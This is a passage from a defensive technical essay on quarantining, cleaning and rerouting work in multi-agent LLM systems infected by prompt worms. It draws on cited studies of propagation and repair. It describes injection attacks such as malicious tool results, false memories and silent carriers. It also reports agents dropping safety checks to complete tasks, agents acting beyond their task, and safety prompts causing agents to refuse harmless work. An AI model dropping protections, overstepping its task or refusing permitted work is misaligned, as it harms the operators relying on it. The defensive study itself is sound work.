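*PropGuard* tries to undo the spread. It records each agent's reply, incoming messages, memory and tool results in every round, and a scoring model picks out the three most suspicious records. A small language model then follows the connections from these records to others that may be part of the same spread. Another model checks which records are harmful, and the harmful ones with no harmful record before them count as sources. PropGuard repairs each source according to its type, for example by cleaning a memory or fetching a tool result again, and then reruns the later steps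 that depended on that source.

*PropGuard* compared these systems using randomly linked GPT-4o-mini agents. The figures are the share of agents behaving wrongly after three rounds.

| Attack | No defence | Pruning (*G-Safeguard*) | Replacing and rewriting (*INFA-Guard*) | Repairing and replaying (*PropGuard*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, common sense | 45% | 27% | 29% | 18% |
| Wrong answers, general knowledge | 44% | 19% | 18% | 12% |
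| Wrong answers, mathematics | 27% | 26% | 22% | 6% |
| Malicious tool results | 48% | 25% | 18% | 7% |
| False memories | 46% | 18% | 12% | 8% |

The systems also use different detectors, so this table does not isolate the effect of the remedy. A version of PropGuard that found the sources in the usual way but pruned them allows a better comparison. In tool attacks, 10% of agents behaved wrongly with this version, compared with 7% with the full system and 25% with G-Safeguard, so most of PropGuard's advantage over G-Safeguard came from finding the right agents.

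Repair made more difference to the group's work. With repair, most agents in the group resisted the tool attack in 97% of tasks, compared with 87% when PropGuard pruned instead. For false memories, the group reached the right answer in 93% of tasks with repair and 85% with pruning. Judging by the percentages, each setting probably had about 60 tasks, so the differences are only five or six tasks.

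INFA-Guard also performed worse in the PropGuard team's tests than in its own team's. *INFA-Guard* reported that tool attacks affected 2% of GPT-4o-mini agents with its defence, 13% with G-Safeguard and 68% with none. The PropGuard team's corresponding figures were 18%, 25% and 48%. Replacing and rewriting beat pruning in both sets of tests, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

PropGuard's case studies, each with eight agents, show that a repair can include a mistake and still produce the right result. In one, attackers had planted false memories in some of the agents. The three records that the scoring model rated most suspicious all came from honest agents that the attackers had influenced. The system still traced the attack to every true source, but it also treated one healthy agent as a source. It cleaned the false memories, regenerated the healthy agent's reply and recovered the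 right answer.

Such a mistake does little harm when agents are answering quiz questions, but in a working company, rerunning a healthy agent's steps could send an email twice. Replacing an agent with a copy of another also suits quizzes better than companies, because a copy of the review agent could not do the mail agent's work. And if the copied agent was a silent carrier that the detector had missed, the operator would create another carrier.

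Rewriting suits an agent that others have persuaded to give a wrong answer, but it does not remove a worm from a startup file, so the filter would have to stay in place until someone cleaned the file. The filter could stop the worm's growth without being perfect. In the 18-agent company with q = 0.4, removing the injected text from 26% of otherwise successful transmissions would bring the growth factor down to 1. With the shared folder open, the filter would have to remove the text from 55% of them and cover the notes as well. But the filter is a language model reading injected text, so it may follow the instructions it is supposed to remove.

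An operator could cut an agent's links as an emergency measure, then replace the agent with a clean copy built for the same role. Repairing the source and replaying later steps is most useful for internal work such as reports and drafts, where repeating a step does no harm.

### Re-infection after cleaning

Cleaning can fail, and one failure may be enough to restart the outbreak. Suppose all 18 agents in the company are infected, and the operator closes every link and cleans every agent. If each cleaning succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 18 end up clean is 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%. On average, 0.9 agents are still infected when the links reopen.

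If the remaining infected agent is a worker and q = 0.4, the new outbreak averages about 26 infections under SIS, counting the worker itself and all reinfections.

Cleaning the agents one at a time with the links open is far worse. Suppose that every cleaning works, but that an infected agent has a 40% chance of reinfecting a cleaned neighbour before its own turn comes. On each of the company's 17 links, one agent is cleaned while the other is still infected. All 18 agents end up clean after one pass only if no reinfection occurs across any of these links. The chance of that is 0.6¹⁷, or about 1 in 6,000, whatever order the operator chooses. If faster cleaning lowered the 40% chance to 5%, all 18 would still end up clean only 42% of the time.

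One person could clean the agents over several days, as long as no path was open from an uncleaned agent to a cleaned one. Jing and colleagues note that shared memory makes rolling back a group of agents much harder than rolling back a single agent. In the invented company, an open notes folder would connect cleaned workers to uncleaned ones even if all the direct links were closed.

Agents released from quarantine are more likely to be clean if they are cleaned more than once or tested after cleaning. The table assumes that failures are independent and that the test catches 80% of agents that are still infected. Agents that fail the test stay in quarantine.

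| Procedure | Chance that no infected agent returns to work |
|---|---|
| One pass, links open, every cleaning works | 0.02% |
| One pass, links closed, 95% of cleanings work | 40% |
| One pass, links closed, followed by the test | 83% |
| Two passes, links closed | 96% |

A second cleaning pass helps only if it can succeed where the first one failed. Suppose all 18 agents load the same formatting skill, and the trusted copy used to restore it has a 5% chance of being infected. If the copy is infected, cleaning fails on all 18 agents; otherwise it succeeds on all of them. Repeating the procedure with the same copy changes nothing. Restoring the files from an independent source would help more.

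### When to release an agent

An agent that behaves well after cleaning may still be infected. A worm could wait for a particular date or phrase, which a short test would probably not include. The operator should therefore base the decision mainly on what has changed, with tests as a further check. Reasonable conditions for release are:

- Every file the agent reads at startup matches a trusted copy, or a person has approved the difference.
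- The agent has new credentials, and the old ones no longer work.
- Someone has checked its pending tasks, its held messages and the actions it took outside the company.
- A change outside the cleaned files, such as a new filter or a protected startup file, makes it harder for the same text to infect the agent again.
- The agent has passed its tests across several restarts.
- Every agent and shared store it will reconnect to has met the same conditions.

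The operator can test the new filter or other protection by giving the saved text to an isolated copy of the agent that has dummy credentials and no outgoing links.

The tests should cover ordinary conversation as well as harmful actions, or they will miss silent carriers. Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that conversation tests can work against a worm that spreads at every opportunity. Of the agents that had saved AgentWorm's text, 85% to 99% passed it on in a single routine exchange, depending on the model. If exchanges were independent, three would expose more than 99% of carriers even at the lower rate. Matsuoka adds that tests should cover the ways an infection can return, including restored backups, profiles synchronised between machines, and contact with other agents.

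The operator also has to check that the agent's protections still work. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) studied agents that recover by themselves after a protective service fails, and found that they may get the task working again by dropping the protection. Suppose the security scanner is offline when the invented company's coding agent returns. The agent may publish its software without a scan, and a test that checks only whether the software was published would count this as a success. The paper proposes attaching the security requirements to the task, so that they still apply if the agent changes its plan, and checking them again just before any sensitive action. In the paper's tests, this prevented every observed loss of protection.

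Reconnecting in stages limits the damage from an agent that passes the tests while still infected. The agent could first receive real work while a person reviews its outgoing messages. The operator could then reopen the links within each team, and then the link between the two routers. Access to the shared folder should come last because the folder connects every worker to every other.

If an infected worker is missed at q = 0.4, keeping the link between the routers closed lowers the average outbreak from about 26 infections to eight. It also confines the outbreak to one team, so the operator would have to re-clean nine agents instead of 18.

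## Rerouting work around the quarantined agents

Cleaning and testing 18 agents can take days, and customers keep sending requests in the meantime. The operator has to decide which jobs other agents should take over, and every job moved to a healthy agent gives the infection a possible new path.

### What counts as still working

An operator can judge whether a company still functions by four measures: the share of tasks it finishes, how many of those are correct, how long they take, and how many roles still have a working agent. A company can do well on some of these and badly on others. If the operator quarantines only the mail agent in the six-agent company, the other five may finish all their tasks correctly and on time while nobody answers the customers.

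The number of finished tasks is the easiest measure to collect and the most likely to mislead. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents more than 29,000 times. In most runs, they lost, delayed or damaged messages between agents, with no attacker involved. Among the tasks that failed after a message arrived readable but incomplete, 76% gave no immediate sign of failure. A report agent might likewise write its summary without the quarantined research agent's findings, and nobody would notice the gap.

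A task can also finish without its safety checks. *The Detour Is the Danger* reports that agents dropped a protection in 41 of 249 runs where the researchers targeted failures at the protective service, and in 9 of 247 runs with random faults. The agent still completed the task in 39 of these 50 runs. An operator should count a rerouted task as finished only if its checks also ran. An attacker could cause such failures, for example by using up the quota of a scanning service that several companies share.

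### Spare capacity and overload

A network's maximum flow is the most work that can get through it. A cut is any set of agents or links whose removal would stop all work from getting through, and the maximum flow equals the capacity of the minimum cut, the one with the least capacity. This cut is the bottleneck, so adding capacity elsewhere doesn't let more work through.

Suppose each worker in the 18-agent company can do five jobs an hour and each router can handle 48. The 16 workers can do 80 jobs an hour and the two routers can handle 96, so the workers are the bottleneck. Jobs arrive at 64 an hour.

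The operator now quarantines one router. If its workers stay idle, the other team can do 40 jobs an hour. If all eight idle workers move to the surviving router, the combined team could do 80 again, but the router can handle only 48. Moving only two workers would also reach 48. The backlog then grows by 16 jobs an hour, so 64 jobs are waiting after a four-hour quarantine. The company needs another four hours to catch up, because at full strength it can do only 16 more jobs an hour than arrive.

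Before the quarantine, each router handled 32 jobs an hour and had spare capacity for 50% more, but it needed enough for 100% more. If one of m equally loaded routers stops, each remaining router needs spare capacity equal to 1/(m − 1) of its usual load. That is 100% for two routers and 25% for five. If two of five routers stop, the other three each need 67%.

Removing one node from a network can overload many others if they have too little spare capacity. In *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, Motter and Lai modelled networks in which every pair of nodes exchanges traffic along the shortest path between them. A node's load is the number of shortest paths that run through it, and its capacity is (1 + α) times its initial load, so α is its spare capacity as a fraction of that load. After removing one node, they recalculated the loads and removed every overloaded node, then repeated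 both steps until none were overloaded.

In simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes with large hubs and 20% spare capacity, removing a single heavily loaded node shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others. With 100% spare capacity, the largest connected piece still shrank by more than 20%. In a network where every node had three links, removing one node caused no cascade even with 5% spare capacity. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025), a review, adds that removing one node at random rarely does much damage in either kind of network. Quarantine is more like removing a heavily loaded node than a random one, because hubs tend to catch infections early.

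The model probably exaggerates the danger for AI agents, since an overloaded agent usually falls behind instead of stopping for good. A cascade becomes more plausible if late jobs time out and their senders resubmit them, which adds to the load that caused the delay.

Switching off more of the network can help. In *Cascade control and defense in complex networks*, Motter simulated networks with 50% spare capacity and removed the most heavily loaded 0.1% of nodes, which left only about 6% of the network connected. When he also removed a suitable share of the least loaded nodes before the cascade began, about 60% stayed connected, because those nodes create more traffic than they carry for others. The company could similarly pause its least urgent jobs. Turning away 16 of the 64 jobs an hour would stop the backlog from growing, and a paused job cannot spread injected text.

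### Rerouting can make the infection grow faster

For one router with n workers, the growth factor is q × √n. The table compares the operator's options at q = 0.4, with no shared store.

| Arrangement | Most jobs an hour | Growth factor | Growth stops if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both routers working | 80 | 1.35 | 0.30 |
| One router removed, its workers idle | 40 | 1.13 | 0.35 |
| One router removed, two of its workers move to the other | 48 | 1.26 | 0.32 |
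| One router removed, all eight workers move to the other | 48 | 1.60 | 0.25 |
| A standby router takes over the idle team, no link between routers | 80 | 1.13 | 0.35 |
| Every worker permanently linked to both routers, nothing removed | 80 | 2.47 | 0.16 |

Moving all eight workers leaves the company with a higher growth factor than it had before the quarantine, because the remaining router becomes a larger hub. Moving only two workers gets just as much work done here. An operator who knows where the bottleneck is can avoid opening links that add risk without adding capacity.

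Permanent backup links are worse. They make the company more dependable on an ordinary day, but they also connect each worker to both routers, which raises the growth factor from 1.35 to 2.47 before anything has gone wrong. The operator could instead prepare the backup links but keep them closed until a router fails, as long as no agent has permission to open them.

A standby router does best in the table, but the workers it takes over may already be infected. If the quarantined router wrote to all eight, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them infects the new router, the same as the chance that they reinfect the old router after it is cleaned. Moving the workers to the surviving router carries the same risk, and if that router is infected, it would infect an average of 3.2 of its own eight workers. The operator should clean the idle workers before giving them a new router.

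Epidemiologists have studied a similar problem with teachers and nurses. *Prudent behaviour accelerates disease transmission* (Scarpino, Allard and Hébert-Dufresne, 2015) models what happens when healthy substitutes replace people in essential roles who fall ill. A substitute teacher, for example, enters a classroom where some of the children may be infected. In a model where everyone mixes at random, replacement always makes the outbreak smaller. In the paper's network model, it helps while the disease is rare but can speed up the spread once the disease is common.

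In their equations, delay can raise the rate of replacement needed to control an outbreak. If people have 20 contacts on average and the transmission rate per contact is 0.175 times the recovery rate, replacing infected people at 2.5 times the recovery rate keeps an outbreak from starting. Once the disease is widespread, ending it takes 6.7 times the recovery rate. These figures assume an infinitely large population, so they don't apply to an 18-agent company, but the order of events matters there too. Scarpino and colleagues also found the acceleration their model predicts in 17 years of American influenza data. They note that the harm disappears if the substitutes are resistant, which for agents could mean a router with a tested filter or a less susceptible model.

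Smaller teams ease the conflict between capacity and containment. Suppose the company had 20 workers under five routers, four to each, with no links between the routers. The growth factor would be 0.4 × √4 = 0.8. If the operator quarantined one router and moved one of its workers to each remaining router, those routers would each need only 25% spare capacity, and the growth factor would rise to 0.89, still below 1. But spreading four uncleaned workers over four teams could spread the infection. By the same calculation as before, there would be a 50% chance that at least one of the four routers caught it. Without links between routers, the company would also lose any work that needs two teams to cooperate.

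### The fewest links that reliability allows

Removing too many links can stop agents from catching one another's mistakes. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) examines when a network can have enough links for agents to check one another but few enough to keep a false claim from spreading.

In the reliability model, each agent has its own answer to a question and receives one from each neighbour. Every answer is independently right with probability p, and the agent goes with the majority. A single neighbour adds nothing, because the two answers either agree or tie. If p is 65%, an agent with two neighbours is right 72% of the time, and one with four is right 76% of the time. To be right 90% of the time, it needs at least 16 neighbours, and this minimum is called k*.

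Contagion sets a maximum. If every agent has k links, the growth factor is q × k, so k has to stay below 1/q. Uneven networks cannot get round this. A network's spectral radius is at least its average number of links, which is at least the smallest number any agent has. If every agent has k* or more links, the growth factor is therefore at least q × k*, and giving every agent exactly k* links achieves that minimum wherever such a network exists. Both conditions hold when

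k* ≤ k < 1/q.

Niu and colleagues work through an example with an invented network of 32 agents, p = 65% and a target of 90%. They multiply each link's exposure of 0.12 by each of three possible chances of adoption to get the values of q below.

| q | Links per agent that keep the growth factor below 1 | Links per agent that meet both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Any number up to 31 | 16 to 31 |
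| 0.04 | Up to 24 | 16 to 24 |
| 0.08 | Up to 12 | None |

At q = 0.4, the limit would be two links per agent. An agent and its two neighbours, voting together, would reach 90% accuracy only if each is right about 80% of the time on its own. If the agents are less accurate, the company would have to lower q or accept more mistakes. The calculation suits agents that answer the same question, but the 18-agent company's workers do different jobs. Most of their links exist to pass on work, so the calculation does not show how many links they need. If agents run the same model, they also make some of the same mistakes, and even 16 neighbours would not be enough to reach 90%.

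The conflict depends on how an agent's contact with others changes when it gains a neighbour. If each infected agent has a fixed total amount of contact and divides it among its neighbours, an extra neighbour reduces the contact over every other link, and the growth factor does not depend on the number of links. An operator could aim for this by capping the total number of messages each agent may send. Backup links would then be much less dangerous. But the cap would slow a router that has to write to many workers, and it would do little against a worm that needs only one message.

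Outbreaks can still differ in size when the growth factor is the same. Niu and colleagues ran 21,000 simulations on 32 agents and counted an outbreak when at least seven adopted the claim. When total exposure was fixed and the growth factor stayed at 1.2, the chance of an outbreak ranged from 16% to 28% depending on the number of links. When exposure per link was fixed instead, at q = 0.04, going from 16 to 30 links raised the growth factor from 0.64 to 1.2 and the chance of an outbreak from 5% to 20%.

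They also tested six copies of grok-4.3, a language model from xAI, on 36 invented tasks with two possible answers. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%. One agent started with a false answer, which its neighbours received with a stated reliability of 80%. On 12 of the tasks, the team let the false answer spread until it stopped.

| Neighbours per agent | Neighbours that adopted the false answer from the first agent | Share of exposed neighbours that adopted it | Other agents that ever adopted it, 12 tasks |
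|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% | 33% |

More links led to more infections only because more agents saw the false answer. The constant 33% comes from the design, because the model trusted the source with the higher stated reliability in all 420 decisions, so only the agents whose sources had stated reliabilities of 74% and 78% could adopt the false answer. The last column stops at 33% for the same reason. With five neighbours, the false answer reaches every agent at once, but with four it had already reached every agent that could adopt it.

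The experiment confirms that the model follows the arithmetic under controlled conditions. It does not measure how easily grok-4.3 adopts a false claim in ordinary work. It also cannot show that a moderate number of links is best, because it did not test accuracy without the false answer.

### When a spare path helps

Zhou and colleagues ran a more practical test of extra links. In two of their three layouts, a worker's results reached the agent making the final decision by only one route. The third, which they call flat, added a direct link from the worker to that agent. With faulty messages, the flat layout completed 53% of tasks and the other two about 3%. Five of the six main faults struck the handover that the extra link bypassed, so a more even mix of faults would narrow the gap. When the fault came before the worker had produced its results, the extra link raised success by less than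 one percentage point.

An older study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), seems to contradict this. When some agents were faulty, a hierarchy lost the least accuracy (5.5%), a flat team lost more (10.5%), and a chain lost the most (23.7%). But the agent at the top of that hierarchy saw several agents' versions of the same answer, while the supervisor in Zhou and colleagues' hierarchy received results from a single worker. In both studies, the layout that did best gave the final agent a second version of the information it needed.

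The extra link is less attractive when the message is hostile, because it let the worker's results bypass the agent that verified them, and a prompt worm could bypass that agent too. Zhou and colleagues also found that another copy of corrupted information didn't help, but fetching the information again from its source did, as long as the fault had not also reached that route. When a research agent is quarantined, this favours linking its replacement to the original web pages rather than to another agent that has read the quarantined agent's notes.

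### Defences that make agents refuse new work

Rerouting requires agents to do unusual things, such as taking jobs from a router they have never worked with. An agent defended against prompt worms may refuse. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured this side effect in a simulated chemistry laboratory with seven agents, using five OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families. An attacker sent one agent instructions to sabotage the laboratory.

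The team tried two kinds of defence. One added safety instructions telling agents to watch for suspicious messages. The other, which the team calls a vaccine, gave each agent a false memory of having handled a malicious message safely. Each had a passive version, which taught agents to refuse, and an active version, which also taught them to warn or help protect other agents. In a separate test, the team sent agents unusual but harmless requests.

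| Defence | Runs without sabotage | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 87% |
| Passive instructions | 87% | 52% |
| Active instructions | 88% | 61% |
| Passive vaccine | 83% | 88% |
| Active vaccine | 90% | 88% |

With active instructions, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o prevented sabotage in every run but accepted only 17% of the harmless requests, compared with 92% without them. The vaccines did not reduce acceptance of harmless requests, so agents can be protected without this loss, at least against the simple attacks the team used. The results also varied by model. The passive vaccine did not make GPT-4o mini safer, and both kinds of instructions made GPT-3.5 less safe.

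Accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation, and these models are old. Still, a warning that lowers q could make healthy agents refuse to take over one another's work. The operator can test for this before an outbreak by sending warned agents harmless jobs from an unfamiliar router.

### Software that finds another route

*Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) describes a system that reroutes work automatically when a tool stops responding. The system represents its tools as a graph with a weight on every link. If a payment service fails, for example, the system sets the weight of that service's links to infinity and finds another route with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the path with the lowest total weight. It calls a language model only if no route is left or something looks risky.

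In 19 scenarios covering customer support, travel booking and content moderation, the system handled all 19 with nine calls to a language model. An agent that reasoned about each step also handled them all but needed 123 calls. A conventional workflow with prepared fallbacks failed without reporting an error in three scenarios where several tools broke at once. In one of these, a customer got a refund but wasn't notified.

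The tests used simulated tools and a simulated language model, and did not cover tools that returned wrong data or hostile text. That gap is crucial for quarantine because, unlike a broken tool that stops answering, a silent carrier responds promptly and passes every health check, so the best-ranked route may run through it.

The operator could include the risk of infection in the routing weights by giving each agent a weight of −ln(1 − r), where r is its probability of being infected. The route with the lowest total weight is then the one most likely to be free of infection, provided the agents' risks are independent. A route through two agents with r = 1% each has a total weight of 0.02, while a shorter one through a single agent with r = 10% has a weight of 0.11. However, r is difficult to estimate because agents that read the same folder may all be infected together.

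Automatic rerouting also needs a rule against dropping safety checks, but enforcing one can leave work unfinished. *The Detour Is the Danger* tested a system that blocks unsafe actions after a protective service has failed. With blocking alone, GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks. It finished 21 of 33 when the system also pointed it to a safe alternative.

### Safer ways to hand over a job

The convenient way to hand over a job is to let the new agent read everything the old one wrote. This worked well after a crash in *LogAct* (2026), where a replacement agent read the crashed agent's log, found that 1,184 items were already done, fixed the slow code and finished the remaining 816 in 0.36 seconds. If a prompt worm had infected the first agent, the log could have contained the injected text, and the replacement would have read it as the record of its own job. Such a log resembles the unsafe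 histories in RogueHandoff-20, which agents often continued.

The table lists four alternatives, which an operator can combine.

| Handover | What the company loses | How the infection could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Restart from the original inputs | Finished work and useful notes | The original input may contain the worm |
| Pass only fixed-format fields | Explanations and details that fit no field | Free-text fields |
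| Use a different model | Some quality, and time for testing | The text may work on both models |
| Have a person approve it | Speed | A tired reviewer approves it |

#### Restarting from the original inputs

A restart removes the infected agent's own writing from the handover. In the crash example, it would repeat 59% of the work, unless someone could check the finished items without opening the log. A restart also does not help if the job began with the infected email. *AgentSys* (2026) uses a language model to strip the untrusted text of anything that looks like an instruction, then restarts the subtask with its original goal. If this keeps failing, the agent stops and returns a standard error message.

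A mail agent has to act on customers' requests, so deleting instructions could remove the requests it needs. The operator could keep the sender's request in a separate field, which a person would fill in for doubtful messages.

#### Passing fixed-format fields

A mail agent could send an order number, a delivery day and a yes-or-no answer about urgency instead of a summary. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes this kind of restriction, in which an agent that reads untrusted material can send only certain types of data, such as whole numbers and yes-or-no values, to the agent that chooses actions. Text can still flow freely in the other direction.

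Restricting messages in only one direction works well between a router and its workers, because an infection keeps growing only if it can spread both ways. With 16 workers under one router, the growth factor is √(16 × q_out × q_back), where q_out applies to messages from the router and q_back to the workers' reports. If q_out stays at 0.4, growth stops once q_back falls below about 0.16. If the reports contain no free text, q_back is zero and an infected worker infects nobody. The router can still send workers ordinary written instructions, but it can no longer read a worker's explanation of why a job went wrong.

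Most fixed formats are less strict and include a field for a summary or comments. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested such a format on 649 malicious emails that had made a single agent send a message without permission. When the agent had to put its summary into a fixed format first, 14% of the attacks still worked. When one agent read the mail and a different agent could send it, 0.3% worked. None worked when both measures were combined.

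Even so, injected material leaked into 64% of the summaries with both measures in place. Cheng and Tsao counted an attack as successful only if the second agent sent the forbidden message, so an agent that carried the injected text without sending that message would have counted as a success for the defence. The leaked fragments may have been too small to infect another agent, so 64% is not a transmission probability. But a worm only has to get its text into the next agent's input, and it could do that through a summary field.

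Another option is to pass the text along unread. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a two-model design in which the model that plans and uses tools sees only a named placeholder for untrusted text. That model can tell a tool to put the text in a reply but cannot base a decision on its contents. The danger returns when another agent reads the text.

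Strict fields can also carry a harmful value. *SPA* (2026) gives the example of a bank account number an attacker has chosen. The agent follows the user's plan exactly and pays the wrong person, even though no instruction was injected. Such a value does not spread between agents like a worm, but the company should still check account numbers against its own records after an infection.

#### Using a different model

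A replacement agent that runs a different model may resist the text that infected the original. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro adopted the infectious text every time it read the material, GPT-OSS-120B 94% of the time, Kimi-K2.6 76% and GPT-5.6 Luna 69%. Suppose the company's surviving router has all 16 workers and switches from DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT-5.6 Luna. If q was 0.4, q_back falls to 0.28 and the growth factor falls from 1.6 to 1.33. The infection would stop growing only if the new model adopted the text less than 39% as often as the old one.

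Different models can share weaknesses because they often learn from overlapping data with similar methods, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out. *Contagion Networks* (2026) measured how preferences for certain ways of solving problems spread among agents running GPT-4o, DeepSeek-chat and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found a growth factor of 1.3. Preferences are not prompt worms, but the result shows that mixing models does not guarantee a growth factor below 1. Changing the model also does little to fix lost information. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, it rescued at most 4.5% of failed tasks, while changing to the flat layout rescued 19% to 27%.

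#### Human approval

A human reviewer can notice a strange request that a filter misses, but can't keep doing so hundreds of times a day. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic both regard approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve, as a core weakness of human review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending a reviewer more requests can therefore make a system less safe.

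Two studies suggest that user approval is a weak safeguard. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), users who had written their own permission rules personally approved 133 of the 148 actions that agents took beyond what their task required. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do.

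If the surviving router handles 48 jobs an hour and a reviewer needs two minutes for each worker's report, one person can review only 30 an hour. Reviewing everything would cut the company's remaining output by more than a third, and the reviewer would soon start skimming. It is more realistic to review only the jobs that were open when the quarantine began. For twenty open jobs, this would be a one-time review of 40 minutes. The reviewer should read the original request and the exact text that the new agent will receive, because an infected agent may have written the summary.
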